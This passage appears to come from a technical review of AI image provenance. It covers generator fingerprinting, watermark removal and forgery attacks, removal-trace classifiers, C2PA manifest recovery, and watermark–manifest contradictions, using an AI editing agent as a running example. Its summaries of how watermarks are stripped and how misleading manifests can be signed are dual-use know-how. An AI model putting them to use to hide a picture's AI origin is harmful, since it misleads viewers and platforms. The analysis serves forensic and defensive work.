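Classifiers handle damaged pictures much better when they are trained on them. Livne and colleagues trained a version of their classifier on pictures with JPEG compression, blur or resizing. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point. Accuracy declined gradually as the damage increased, and heavy blur was the hardest condition. LIDA also worked well on JPEG-compressed pictures, though Wang and colleagues tested only quality 85 and above. Blur was harder for it because blurring directly changes the low-order bits. Even so, they report that its features from blurred pictures separated generators better than features computed from the full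 colours of undamaged pictures.

An agent that crops, resizes and exports a picture would apply several such changes to it. Livne and colleagues applied at most one change to each training picture. Yao and Juarez also applied the changes separately and left multi-step processing to future work.

### Deliberate removal and forgery

Someone may also alter a picture to hide its source or to make it appear to come from another generator. Yao and Juarez tested both, using changes too small to see. Attackers who fully knew the attribution method could often hide the source in more than 80% of pictures. Attackers without that knowledge still succeeded in more than 50% for many methods. No method was both accurate and robust against every kind of attacker.

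Forgery was harder, because the attacker had to make the method attribute the picture to one particular wrong generator out of 11. Attackers without access to the method succeeded on at most about 26% of pictures, while those with full access succeeded on nearly all pictures for four of the methods. A forged fingerprint could do more harm than a missing one, because it could implicate a company whose model had nothing to do with the picture.

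Most of these methods are public, so an attacker can study what they measure. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) propose keeping part of the test secret. For each generator, the person checking pictures uses a secret key to choose some pixel positions, then trains a network on that generator's pictures to predict the values there. Each network makes smaller errors on pictures from its own generator, so the generator whose network makes the smallest error on a picture is its likely source.

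SPRINT identified the right source for 99.17% of pictures when choosing among 12 generators and 98.83% when choosing among six closely related versions of one model. Attempts to remove or forge the traces succeeded about 1% of the time or less. These results assume that SPRINT's key stays secret and that attackers can't test pictures on the detector and learn from its output. A public website that checked anyone's uploads would let them do that, so SPRINT suits an auditor better than an open service.

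### Whose traces remain after a second model?

#### Inpainting

As with watermarks, the answer depends on whether the tool changes the pixels outside the edited region. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spliced edits, in which the tool pastes only the new region into the original picture, from fully regenerated ones, in which it returns the model's version of the whole frame. Methods that locate edits can find a spliced region because its traces differ from those around it. Full regeneration removes that difference, so these methods can't show which part the user asked to change, though detectors may still recognise the picture as synthetic.

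Detectors seem to rely heavily on the faint changes that a model's autoencoder makes outside the edited region. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) took edits in which the model had regenerated the whole image and restored the original pixels outside the edited region, leaving all the AI-made content in place. The accuracy of commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%, close to guessing.

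If the inpainting service in the running example splices its patch into the street scene, a detector may therefore miss the edit and classify the picture as a camera photograph. If the service returns the regenerated frame, the same detector may classify the whole picture as synthetic, although only the passer-by was removed. Full regeneration may still leave evidence of where the edit was. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) trained a system to recognise the different kind of trace that regeneration leaves, which improved the results of existing methods for locating edits by up to 28% compared with an older noise-based signal.

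#### Another model's autoencoder

Passing a picture through an autoencoder can hide its origin, even if nothing is edited. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) reports that real photographs processed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder could be mistaken for synthetic ones, and that the processing hid the traces examiners use to identify a camera model. A detector designed for the problem could still distinguish untouched photographs, processed photographs and fully synthetic pictures.

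A generated picture passed through a second autoencoder does not always take on that autoencoder's fingerprint. Chen and colleagues passed pictures from several models through the autoencoder of another family, then attributed them in sets of 16. Pictures from SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were still attributed to their original family in 19 to 24 of 24 sets. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, each passed through the other's autoencoder, were attributed to their original family in only 3 and 1 of 24 sets, respectively. When the researchers used the 2.1 decoder to produce pictures from 1.5's internal representations, all 24 sets matched 2.1.

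This was a mild test, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. An editing model also changes the internal representation before decoding it. That should erase more of the earlier model's traces, but Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

#### Upscaling and restyling

Mareen and colleagues found that generative upscaling significantly weakened the traces used to detect synthetic pictures and locate edits. The upscaler's own fingerprint may plausibly replace them, since the upscaler adds new fine detail, and transplanted fine detail misled Livne and colleagues' classifier. However, Mareen and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier could identify the upscaler. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that a new fingerprint appears. In that study, detectors could distinguish the output of six watermark-removal tools from clean pictures,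 so those tools left traces of their own.

The same reasoning applies to the watercolour step, which redraws everything. But identifying a commercial editor from its output is difficult. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) tested this on six services, where guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Two methods that used only the edited picture were right 22.2% and 37.3% of the time, and could recognise only services that redraw a picture heavily. A method that compared the edited picture with the original was right 51.3% of the time.

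#### Recovering a whole sequence

*Modelship Attribution* comes closest to testing an agent's chain of edits. The researchers replaced the nose, eyes, mouth and eyebrows in random order, using one of three face-editing tools for each edit and every tool at least once. Later edits often overwrote the fingerprints of earlier ones. One tool, StyleMapGAN, regenerates the whole picture, and its outputs had very similar frequency patterns whichever edits came before.

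The researchers therefore trained a system to recognise how each tool typically alters a face. It recovered the complete sequence of tools for 76.0% of pictures when it could use intermediate versions, and for 64.5% when it had only the finished picture. That is far better than chance, but the possible answers were limited to these three tools and at most four edits to a face. An investigator with a picture from the web would not know which tools to consider. An agent's operator could save the intermediate pictures, but would probably also have a log that names each tool.

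### What a fingerprint can add

If the photographer's watercolour reached a newspaper without a manifest or a watermark, a fingerprint might suggest which company's model restyled it, and the newspaper could ask that company for its records. The fingerprint would probably reveal nothing about the camera, the crop or the missing passer-by.

A match is more likely to be right when the generator was already a likely source of the picture. Suppose that a classifier recognises 95% of the pictures from one generator and wrongly attributes 1% of all other pictures to it. If that generator made 100 of 10,000 pictures, the classifier would correctly attribute 95 pictures to it and wrongly attribute 99, so fewer than half of the matches would be right. If the generator made half of the pictures, 99% of the matches from the same classifier, with the same error rates, would be right.

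Several pictures from one source give much stronger evidence than a single one. Chen and colleagues measured how well their system separated unfamiliar generators from known ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63 with single pictures and 0.89 with sets of eight. But when two of the eight pictures came from another generator, the false-alarm rate rose to about 26%, against a target of 5%.

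Unknown processing causes a similar problem. When Chen and colleagues set their threshold using pictures processed the same way as the test pictures, 2% of sets from known generators caused false alarms. When they used unprocessed pictures to set it, 35% did. To calibrate the test for a picture an agent has edited, an investigator would need to know which tools the agent used, but that is often what the investigator hopes to learn from the fingerprint.

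## How well do the marks withstand deliberate removal?

Anyone can delete a C2PA manifest from a file without changing the picture. Removing an invisible watermark is harder, because the person has to damage something they can't see while keeping the picture usable.

In published tests, skilled attackers have removed most of the watermarks they targeted. But their tools usually leave traces of their own, which a trained classifier can often recognise.

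### Accident and intent

The photographer in the running example might ask an AI editor to turn a watermarked street scene into a watercolour without thinking about the watermark. Someone else might make the same request partly hoping to remove the watermark. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) calls the second case opportunistic editing and distinguishes it from an adaptive attack, in which someone tailors the changes to defeat a particular detector.

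An agent can return identical files to a user who wanted the mark removed and to one who didn't, so the pixels can't show the user's intent. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as messages or the agent's log.

A watermark can survive most ordinary edits and still fail against deliberate removal. One that survives 95% of ordinary edits works well for most honest users, but someone trying to remove it needs only one edit from the other 5%.

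### What the theory proves

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit for watermarks that change a picture's pixels only slightly. Their attacker has the marked picture but not the secret key, and can't query the detector. The result depends on a ratio, r, which compares the size of the change the watermark made with the amount of random variation introduced in removing it. If a detector wrongly flags a share α of unmarked pictures, the share β of marked pictures that it misses after the removal is at least

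β ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In Lee and Cho's terms, no detector, existing or future, can do better than one whose scores follow two equal bell curves separated by d′ = r. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector can find at most 75% of the marks if r is 3, 9% if r is 1, and 3% if r is 0.5.

Adding more random variation to a picture makes watermark removal more certain but makes the original picture harder to preserve. Zhao and colleagues removed three of the four watermarks they tested from nearly every picture while keeping image quality high. The fourth, StegaStamp, resisted removal best and had also altered the pictures most, as expected from the theory.

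The proof's bound can be weak for watermarks that change what a picture shows, for instance by moving a cloud. The pixels of the marked and unmarked pictures can then differ greatly, which makes r large. Zhao and colleagues suggested this approach as a defence and gave Tree-Ring as an example. But Tree-Ring later did worst of the eight watermarks in Lee and Cho's editing tests, so a watermark can still be fragile even when the bound is weak.

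Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, reached a broader conclusion about generated text and images. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously reducing the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

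- The attacker can judge whether another output answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small random changes with a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a practical number of these changes leads to an output that no longer depends on the starting point. Mathematicians call this rapid mixing.

The result holds even if the key and the detector are secret. Watermarked outputs can make up only a small share of all good outputs, because otherwise the detector would flag too many unmarked ones. An attacker who can move freely among good outputs will therefore probably reach one without a mark.

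This attacker's output must match the original's quality, but its content can differ. That may be enough for someone who wants any attractive picture of a harbour, but someone who wants to pass off a particular photograph needs the same scene. The theorem is therefore a weaker threat to a mark on the photographer's street scene than to one on a stock illustration.

Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a model that can produce good work can probably also judge it. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on text and found them doubtful. After as many as 1,000 changes, a language model could still tell which of two originals a text came from in 98.8% of tests, and stronger models identified the original in the rest. The best automatic judge of quality often disagreed with people.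 Attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, but the success rate fell to about 10% once human reviewers ruled out texts whose quality had dropped. The results show that removing a watermark can be difficult in practice even when the theory permits it, though the rates don't carry over to images.

### Attacks in practice

WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, exposed weaknesses in several modern image watermarks. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the NeurIPS 2024 removal challenge removed a variety of watermarks while keeping image quality high. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's deployed SynthID-Image system also failed in a small test, although a version of SynthID survived ordinary processing almost every time in Google's own study.

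These results cover whether the watermark is gone and whether the picture still looks good. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as ordinary also needs the removal to go undetected.

### Removal can leave evidence

*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* tested whether the output of six removal tools could pass as ordinary pictures. For each tool, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish processed pictures from clean ones. The largest training and test collections started from about 158,000 pictures, half clean and half processed. Some pictures in both halves also went through ordinary changes, such as cropping or JPEG compression, so that the classifier couldn't treat those changes as signs of removal.

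At a target of 1% false positives, the classifiers recognised between 99.1% and 99.95% of the processed pictures. At 0.1%, they recognised between 93.7% and 99.8%. A single classifier trained on all six tools recognised 97.6% at the 1% target and 82.4% at the 0.1% target.

The researchers checked that the classifiers weren't relying on file size or metadata. For one tool, file size alone was a useful clue until they saved every picture in a format that made all the files equally large. Removing this clue didn't change the classifier's accuracy.

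They also tested whether any single picture met all of an attacker's requirements. Five of the tools each processed 150 pictures that carried PRC, one of the noise-based watermarks in Lee and Cho's tests. The table shows how many pictures met each requirement.

| Tool | Watermark no longer detected | Picture close to the original | Removal not recognised | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
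| Zhang and colleagues | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool A | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool B | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool C | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 750 pictures met all three conditions. With 150 pictures per tool, a tool that scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to 2%.

The table also shows the limits of both theoretical results. The tool from Zhao and colleagues left the watermark detectable in 149 pictures. This doesn't contradict their proof, which covers watermarks that slightly change the finished pixels, because PRC embeds its mark through the starting noise. The tool from Zhang and colleagues removed every mark but often produced a picture too different from the original. This isn't a failure by their own standard, which requires equal quality but not a close likeness.

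#### What the classifiers recognise

The classifiers detect processing by a removal tool, whether or not it removed a watermark. They flagged 99.8% of pictures from the tool by Zhao and colleagues, even though the watermark was still readable in nearly all the marked pictures it processed. A positive result therefore doesn't prove that a picture has lost a watermark or ever had one.

This matters for an editing agent because several removal tools use the same kinds of generative model as ordinary editors. The researchers ran lighter, harmless versions of the processing for five of the tools, and the classifiers flagged 0.4% to 4% of the results. But they didn't test harmless processing as strong as the removal tools', so their results don't show how often the classifiers would flag a picture that an agent had inpainted, upscaled and restyled without trying to remove a mark.

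Each classifier had also been trained on the tool it had to detect, whereas an investigator may face an unfamiliar one. Evennou and Kijak (2026) tested this situation in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*. They applied two post-hoc watermarks and four removal methods to 5,000 photographs, and trained one classifier for all four methods. Its average score was 0.998 (0.5 is chance) on methods it had seen in training. When they withheld each method from training in turn, the average score on the withheld method was 0.902, and the lowest was 0.767.

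The classifier was much weaker at a strict threshold, even on familiar methods. The table shows the share of processed pictures it recognised, with ranges covering the two watermarks.

| Removal method | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to recognise | 99.8% | 80–82% |
| Two intermediate methods | 87–90% | 34–43% |
| Hardest to recognise | 68–69% | 25% |

Evennou and Kijak argue that effective removal tends to damage the picture more, which makes it easier to detect. Their results only partly support this. Of the four removal methods, the one that was hardest to detect defeated TrustMark, one of the two watermarks, in 98% of pictures, slightly more often than any other method.

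Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RemTraceNet*, found that classifiers can learn to recognise a known process from few examples. They trained separate classifiers for 23 processes, mostly with 100 processed pictures each, and tested them on ten watermarks, five of which were absent from training. On average, the classifiers recognised 83–88% of processed pictures at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Yang and colleagues set the thresholds on the test pictures, using only 100 unprocessed pictures at a time.

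Twelve of the 23 processes that Yang and colleagues tested were ordinary distortions rather than dedicated removal tools, so attacks aren't the only processes that leave traces a classifier can learn. They didn't systematically test the re-encoding that platforms apply to uploads. They conclude that their classifier can support other evidence about a picture's history but can't establish an attacker's intent.

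*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports no obvious, consistent artefacts after removal. The other studies found traces using trained classifiers, which can pick up patterns too faint for a person to notice.

#### Hiding the traces

Ordinary sharing can weaken the traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* reports that after moderate JPEG compression of one tool's output, detection fell from 99.8% to 74.5% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 98.3% to 28.2% at 0.1%. The paper suggests training classifiers on images compressed in the same way, but doesn't test this.

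An attacker with full access to a classifier can also learn to evade it. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered one tool's output until the original classifier missed 99.97% of the pictures. A newly trained classifier then separated the altered pictures from clean ones perfectly. In three further rounds, attempts to fool the latest classifier succeeded on at most 1.4% of pictures. The researchers didn't check whether the watermark was still absent from these pictures, so the experiment tested only whether traces could be hidden.

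They also proved that a watermark can, in principle, be removed without a trace. In a simplified version of their argument, the fine detail of a clean picture behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, and a watermark biases the results. A remover that replaced all the tosses with new fair ones would produce the same kind of detail as a clean picture. Even a detector with the secret key would flag the remover's output only as often as it wrongly flagged clean pictures.

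In real pictures, natural-looking detail depends on the content, so brickwork needs different detail from sky. The researchers don't know how to build a remover for real watermarking systems that accounts for this. Their experiments therefore show a weakness in current tools that future ones might not share.

### What policy can expect from a mark

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act calls for markings that are "sufficiently reliable and robust", and California's SB 942 for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A watermark might meet such a standard when people crop and repost pictures, but fail it when an expert tries to remove the mark.

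Protection against careless reuse is still worth having. Zhang and colleagues say that even weak watermarks can help developers keep AI-generated material out of training data, make misinformation harder to produce, and let people trace individual images.

Classifiers that look for signs of removal can add to this, but a platform shouldn't treat their results as proof of wrongdoing. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploaded pictures have been through a removal tool, and a classifier detects 40% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 400 of the altered pictures and about 1,000 others, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Evennou and Kijak recommend using their classifier in mass screening only to select pictures for further review.

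A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, 200 of those were watermarked, and 180 of the marks are still readable. Even if the detector makes no mistakes, 120 of the 820 pictures without a detected mark are AI-generated, or about 15%, compared with 30% of the whole collection. If a picture came from someone who routinely removes watermarks, the absence of a mark wouldn't lower the probability that it is AI-generated at all.

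## Can a lost record be recovered, and what if the marks disagree?

When a tool drops a C2PA manifest, a copy may still exist in an online store, which C2PA (2025) calls a manifest repository. If the picture has a soft binding, meaning a watermark or a perceptual hash, it can be used to find that copy. C2PA calls a manifest that can be found this way a Durable Content Credential. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), John Collomosse and Andy Parsons described manifest, watermark and hash in 2024 as the three pillars of durable provenance.

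Recovering a record can also reveal that it conflicts with the pixels, and a chain of honest edits can cause that conflict as easily as a forger can.

### How a lookup works

Someone has to prepare for recovery before the manifest disappears. Suppose the photographer's software adds a watermark to the street scene before the agent receives it. The watermark is far too small to hold a manifest, so it carries an identifier. In the mode that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, Adobe's TrustMark carries 61 usable bits, enough for about 2.3 quintillion identifiers. The software records the identifier in the manifest, signs the manifest, and sends a copy to a repository.

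The agent then crops the picture with a library that drops the manifest. C2PA specifies how the next tool can get it back:

1. The tool reads the identifier from the pixels.
2. It sends the identifier and the name of the watermarking method to a lookup service, which returns a list of matching manifests. The list may be empty, and by default it has at most ten entries.
3. The tool downloads a manifest from the list, normally together with the older manifests stored with it.
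4. A program or a person compares the picture with what the manifest describes.

With a perceptual hash, the tool computes a code from the picture, or uploads the whole picture, and the service looks for the nearest stored code. This works for pictures that never had a watermark, as long as somebody registered them. Because the match is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

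The tool can then list the recovered manifest as an ingredient in its own manifest. Since version 2.2, the C2PA specification has had fields for recording that a manifest came from a soft-binding lookup.

A company can also plan for tools that strip manifests, like the broadcaster's older equipment in C2PA's guidance. In one C2PA use case, the company's software watermarks a signed photograph when it arrives and stores the manifest internally so that newer software can restore it at the end of the workflow. An agent's operator could take the same steps before and after using any tool that drops manifests.

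### What the recovered record leaves out

If the inpainting service looks up the photographer's manifest before it edits the street scene, the crop is the only step missing from the final history. Much more is lost if every tool drops the manifest and nobody looks for it until the watercolour is finished, because the recovered manifest describes an uncropped photograph with the passer-by still in it and contains nothing about AI.

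A program that displayed the recovered manifest as the watercolour's own history would wrongly identify an AI-redrawn picture as a camera photograph. The program should present the manifest as the record of an earlier version.

Comparing an edited picture with its original can recover some of the missing information about what changed. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited parts of registered pictures, aligned the results with the originals and mapped the pixels that differed. They scored each map for accuracy, with 1 meaning that it marked exactly the edited area. Maps of replaced text scored 0.93, but maps of regions filled in by an inpainting network scored only 0.56, because a well-filled plain background changes few pixels.

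That test assumed access to the full original. A C2PA repository only has to store the manifest. The manifest may include a thumbnail, but the thumbnail may be too small to show that a distant passer-by was removed.

A matching hash doesn't show whether someone changed a picture, because a good hash ignores small changes. SSCD, a neural network trained to find copies, still matched 99% of pictures after edits that covered 1% of the frame, but only 33% when the edits covered a quarter of it. Removing a small figure from the street would therefore probably leave the match intact, so the hash would still help find the photograph.

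### How often a lookup finds the right record

Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked product photographs with TrustMark, altered them in 35 ways, such as compression, cropping, rotation and added text, and tried to identify each altered copy from its watermark. They also used DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image network whose output can serve as a perceptual hash, to search for the copies in a registry of about 99,000 pictures. The researchers work for a company that develops provenance software, but it made none of the methods they compared.

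TrustMark's decoder recovered the exact identifier from 62% of the copies, and DINOv2-S found the right picture for 61%. At least one of the two succeeded for 69%. Replacing DINOv2-S with the strongest hash raised this to 78%, but its developers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial research. These averages depend on the 35 changes the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often recovery would work on a real platform.

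Combining the two methods had limited benefit because they often failed on the same copies. Neither worked on copies that had been heavily cropped, rotated by 15 degrees or more, or pasted onto another photograph.

If an agent's first edit is a crop, that edit alone could defeat some recovery methods. After a crop that kept 70% of each side, TrustMark's decoder read only about 60% of the bits correctly, too few to recover an identifier. PDQ, a hash from Meta, never ranked the right picture first, whereas DINOv2-S did so for 91% of the cropped copies.

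None of the 35 changes redrew the whole picture with a generative model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a single edit by FLUX.1 Kontext often made the TrustMark watermark undetectable. Recovering an identifier is harder than detecting a mark. The best time to look up a record is therefore before the first generative edit, while the watermark is still readable and the picture still resembles the original.

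#### Every bit has to be right

Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta, kept 98.8% of its bits after moderate JPEG compression at one of its lower strengths, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the pictures. One wrong bit turns the identifier into a different number, which probably matches no manifest. TrustMark includes spare bits for correcting errors, and its decoder recovered the complete identifier from every picture in the same test.

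#### Which version to register

A watermark can also interfere with a hash, because adding it changes the picture. For 62% of the watermarked pictures, the image code of the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard, no longer matched that of the unmarked original. When the registry held codes computed before watermarking, ISCC's detection rate on altered copies fell from 47% to 19%. A service that uses both methods therefore has to compute the hash after adding the watermark.

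The type of processor can also affect a hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues computed hashes for the same 200 files on two types of processor. Most of the methods gave matching results, but one older hash, Marr–Hildreth, differed for 89% of the files. For 23 of them, the difference was so large that the two hashes of the same picture did not count as a match.

### False matches

A lookup can fail to find a picture's history, or it can wrongly return the history of a different picture. The risk of a false match differs between watermarks and hashes.

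TrustMark's decoder reported a valid message on at least one of four attempts for between 6% and 15% of unmarked pictures, depending on the version. A recovery service can catch these errors by checking whether the message matches an identifier in its repository. If the accidental messages are spread evenly over the 61-bit range and the repository holds ten million identifiers, the chance that any given one belongs to a real manifest is about four in a trillion. The error matters mainly if a program reports "watermark found" without checking that the identifier exists.

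Hash searches produce more false matches as the registry grows, because the service compares each picture with every stored code. If the registry holds N pictures and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, the expected number of false matches per search is N × p. With 100,000 pictures and a p of one in ten million, the service would average one false match per hundred searches. With ten million pictures, it would average one per search. To return to one per hundred, it would need a p of one in a billion, which is lower than the benchmark could test.

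Near-copies were a bigger problem than the choice of hash. The product catalogue contained recoloured and rearranged versions of the same designs. When Kazempourradi and colleagues treated these as different pictures and set the threshold to exclude them, DINOv2-S's detection rate fell from 63% to 19%, and every other method they compared in this way fell to 24% or less. A second check comparing local details in the two pictures didn't improve detection, because near-copies share those details too.

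An agent could easily create this problem for itself. If it generates six candidates for one edit and registers them all, a later search may return the manifest of the wrong candidate, which shows the same scene but lists slightly different edits.

### Who runs the store, and what it can reveal

C2PA has no central repository for manifests and leaves storage to separate operators, who set their own privacy policies. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, for example, lets developers look up manifests by the identifier in a TrustMark watermark. A newspaper or an agent's operator could run a private store.

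Recovering a record therefore requires knowing which watermark to look for and whom to ask. In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding methods had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks, and many are proprietary. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) describes an alternative for broadcasters, a soft binding with an open-standard watermark. A readable identifier still can't recover the record if the operator has deleted the manifest or closed the store.

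Lookups can also disclose who is interested in a picture. A tool may upload the whole picture, or it may read the watermark locally and send only the identifier. Sending only the identifier reveals less, but the lookup service's operator still learns that someone has come across that picture.

Published hashes leak information as well. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct small thumbnails from hashes alone, and the results often showed the right colours, layout and type of object. For the leakiest hash, the thumbnail correctly identified the original among 5,000 pictures in 1.9% of attempts, about 95 times the rate of guessing. Mixing a secret key into the hash reduced the success rate to chance for an attacker with the wrong key. The researchers recommend keeping unprotected hashes on the server and out of manifests.

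#### The identifier in Microsoft Paint

An identifier in the pixels can also trace a picture to the person who made it. In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, Li (2026) reverse-engineered the two Windows programs. On some newer PCs, Paint generates pictures with a model on the user's own computer, but it still sends the text prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the moderated prompt with a GUID, a 128-bit number meant to be unique, and Paint hides the GUID in the picture.

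The hidden message is 144 bits long, made up of a fixed byte, the 16 bytes of the GUID, and an error-checking byte. Paint embeds each bit at least three times. If it can't add the watermark, it returns an error instead of the picture. Users can turn off the visible Copilot logo in the corner, but this doesn't affect the invisible watermark. Microsoft does disclose that Paint attaches C2PA metadata to AI-generated pictures.

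A watermark that only identified Paint could be the same in every picture, but a GUID issued for each request could link a picture to its prompt, and perhaps to an account. Whether Microsoft can make that link depends on what its server keeps, which an analysis of the program on the user's computer can't reveal.

Manifest recovery nevertheless needs this design, in which the pixels carry a unique number and a server may be able to look up what it refers to. Someone who removes a manifest for legitimate privacy reasons, such as hiding a location, would leave that number in place.

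### A valid manifest on a watermarked AI picture

Software normally checks the manifest and the watermark separately. Alexander Nemecek and colleagues showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026) that a picture can pass both checks while the results contradict each other. The manifest recorded ordinary editing and didn't mention AI, while the watermark identified the picture as AI-generated.

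They sort pictures by whether software finds a valid manifest and whether it detects an AI watermark:

| | No AI watermark detected | AI watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | "Silent Zone": no evidence from either source | "Fragile Provenance": only the watermark indicates AI |
| Valid manifest | "Authenticated Content": only the manifest describes the origin | "Verified Synthetic" if the manifest discloses AI; "Authenticated Fake" if it doesn't |

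The experiment used 500 pictures generated with SDXL, each with a 256-bit Pixel Seal watermark. A watermark counted as detected if the decoder read more than 75% of its bits (192 of 256) correctly.

They then signed the watermarked pictures with two kinds of manifest. The honest manifest listed the action as c2pa.created, the source type as trainedAlgorithmicMedia, and the software as Stable Diffusion XL. The misleading one listed the action as c2pa.edited and the software as an invented photo editor, and gave no source type. Both used the same certificate and a genuine time-stamp.

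The researchers also altered the watermarked pictures before adding the misleading manifest, to test whether the contradiction survived ordinary handling. They compressed one set as JPEGs at quality 80. They gave the second set a 10% crop around the centre and resized it to the original dimensions. For the third, they imitated a screenshot by shrinking each picture to 75%, compressing it at quality 70 and enlarging it again.

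| Set of 500 pictures | Lowest bit accuracy | State assigned to all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark, no manifest | 41.0% | Silent Zone |
| Watermark only | 97.3% | Fragile Provenance |
| Watermark, honest manifest | 97.3% | Verified Synthetic |
| Watermark, misleading manifest | 97.3% | Authenticated Fake |
| Misleading manifest, after JPEG compression | 97.3% | Authenticated Fake |
| Misleading manifest, after crop and resize | 90.2% | Authenticated Fake |
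| Misleading manifest, after imitation screenshot | 90.6% | Authenticated Fake |

The joint check compares the two results and applies the rules in the first table. It classified all 3,500 pictures correctly.

Nemecek and colleagues also uploaded one picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that displays manifests. Without a manifest, the site showed no credential. With the honest manifest, it labeled the picture as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it labeled the picture as human-edited, with no indication of AI. The site doesn't check for watermarks, so what a visitor saw depended only on the attached manifest.

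### How much the perfect score proves

The experiment shows that the contradiction can exist and that a program can find it. The perfect score is weaker evidence of how a joint check would perform on a platform. Once the software has read the manifest and the watermark correctly, the rules can produce only one answer, so the score mainly reflects how well Pixel Seal survived three mild changes. All seven sets also came from the same 500 pictures, so a perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% in any one set.

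The test sets didn't include the case that matters most to photographers, a valid manifest on a picture without an AI watermark. Every test picture came from SDXL, so the experiment doesn't show how often the joint check would wrongly flag a real photograph.

A false watermark match is very unlikely at this threshold, since requiring only 167 matching bits would already keep such errors below about one in a million. But the stricter threshold also means that a picture with 180 correct bits counts as unmarked, even though it almost certainly carries the watermark.

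That matters after a generative edit, which the experiment didn't include. If an edit pushed the mark below the threshold, the misleading manifest would be the only evidence left, and the joint check would classify the picture as "Authenticated Content". Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably more dangerous than the contradiction, because comparing the two marks can't reveal it.

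#### Would a strict validator accept the manifest?

Nemecek and colleagues signed the pictures with certificates they had made themselves. Verify showed a warning that the issuer wasn't recognised, so a careful reader might not have trusted the pictures. They argue that a certificate from a recognised company would remove the warning but not the contradiction. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a commercial editor.

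The misleading manifest's list of actions raises a further doubt. As printed in the paper, the list contains only c2pa.edited, but C2PA has required a c2pa.created or c2pa.opened action since version 2.1. *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, whose signing software the researchers used, adds that the required action must come first.

If the printed example is complete, the manifest violated the rule, and a validator that enforced the rule would have grounds to reject it. Verify flagged only the issuer. Perhaps the signing software added an opening action that the example leaves out, or perhaps Verify didn't enforce the requirement; the paper doesn't show which.

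But enforcing the rule wouldn't remove the contradiction. An editor that opens an unlabelled AI picture can record c2pa.opened, name the picture as a parent of unknown provenance, list its own edits and sign the manifest. That manifest follows the rule but contains nothing about AI.

The paper's claim that C2PA doesn't require disclosure of generative origins is also somewhat too broad, because C2PA has a rule on source types for pictures that a generative model has modified. But that rule can't help when an ordinary editing program receives an unlabeled AI picture and nothing indicates where it came from.

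### The same contradiction without a lie

An honest agent can produce an "Authenticated Fake" by using its tools in an unlucky order. Suppose the inpainting service removes the passer-by, adds an AI watermark to the picture and signs a manifest that discloses the edit. The agent then resizes the picture with a plain code library, which drops the manifest. Finally, it adjusts the colours in an editing program that supports C2PA, and the program records the colour change and signs a new manifest.

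Every signed statement is true. The finished picture nevertheless has a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI, and pixels that carry an AI watermark.

Recovering the lost record can make the picture look even more suspicious. If the editing program finds the photographer's original manifest and attaches it, the history shows a camera capture followed by a colour adjustment, and omits the AI edit. Both marks are accurate, because the camera recorded the scene and a model later altered it, but a reader could easily conclude that the camera record is false.

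The joint check could flag an agent that disclosed everything. Nemecek and colleagues describe the check as looking for the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia, but the proper value for a photograph with an inpainted patch is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. A program that searched only for the first value would treat the correct label as a failure to disclose. It would also miss a disclosure in an older manifest if it read only the newest one. The experiment couldn't reveal either problem because its pictures were entirely AI-generated and had one manifest each.

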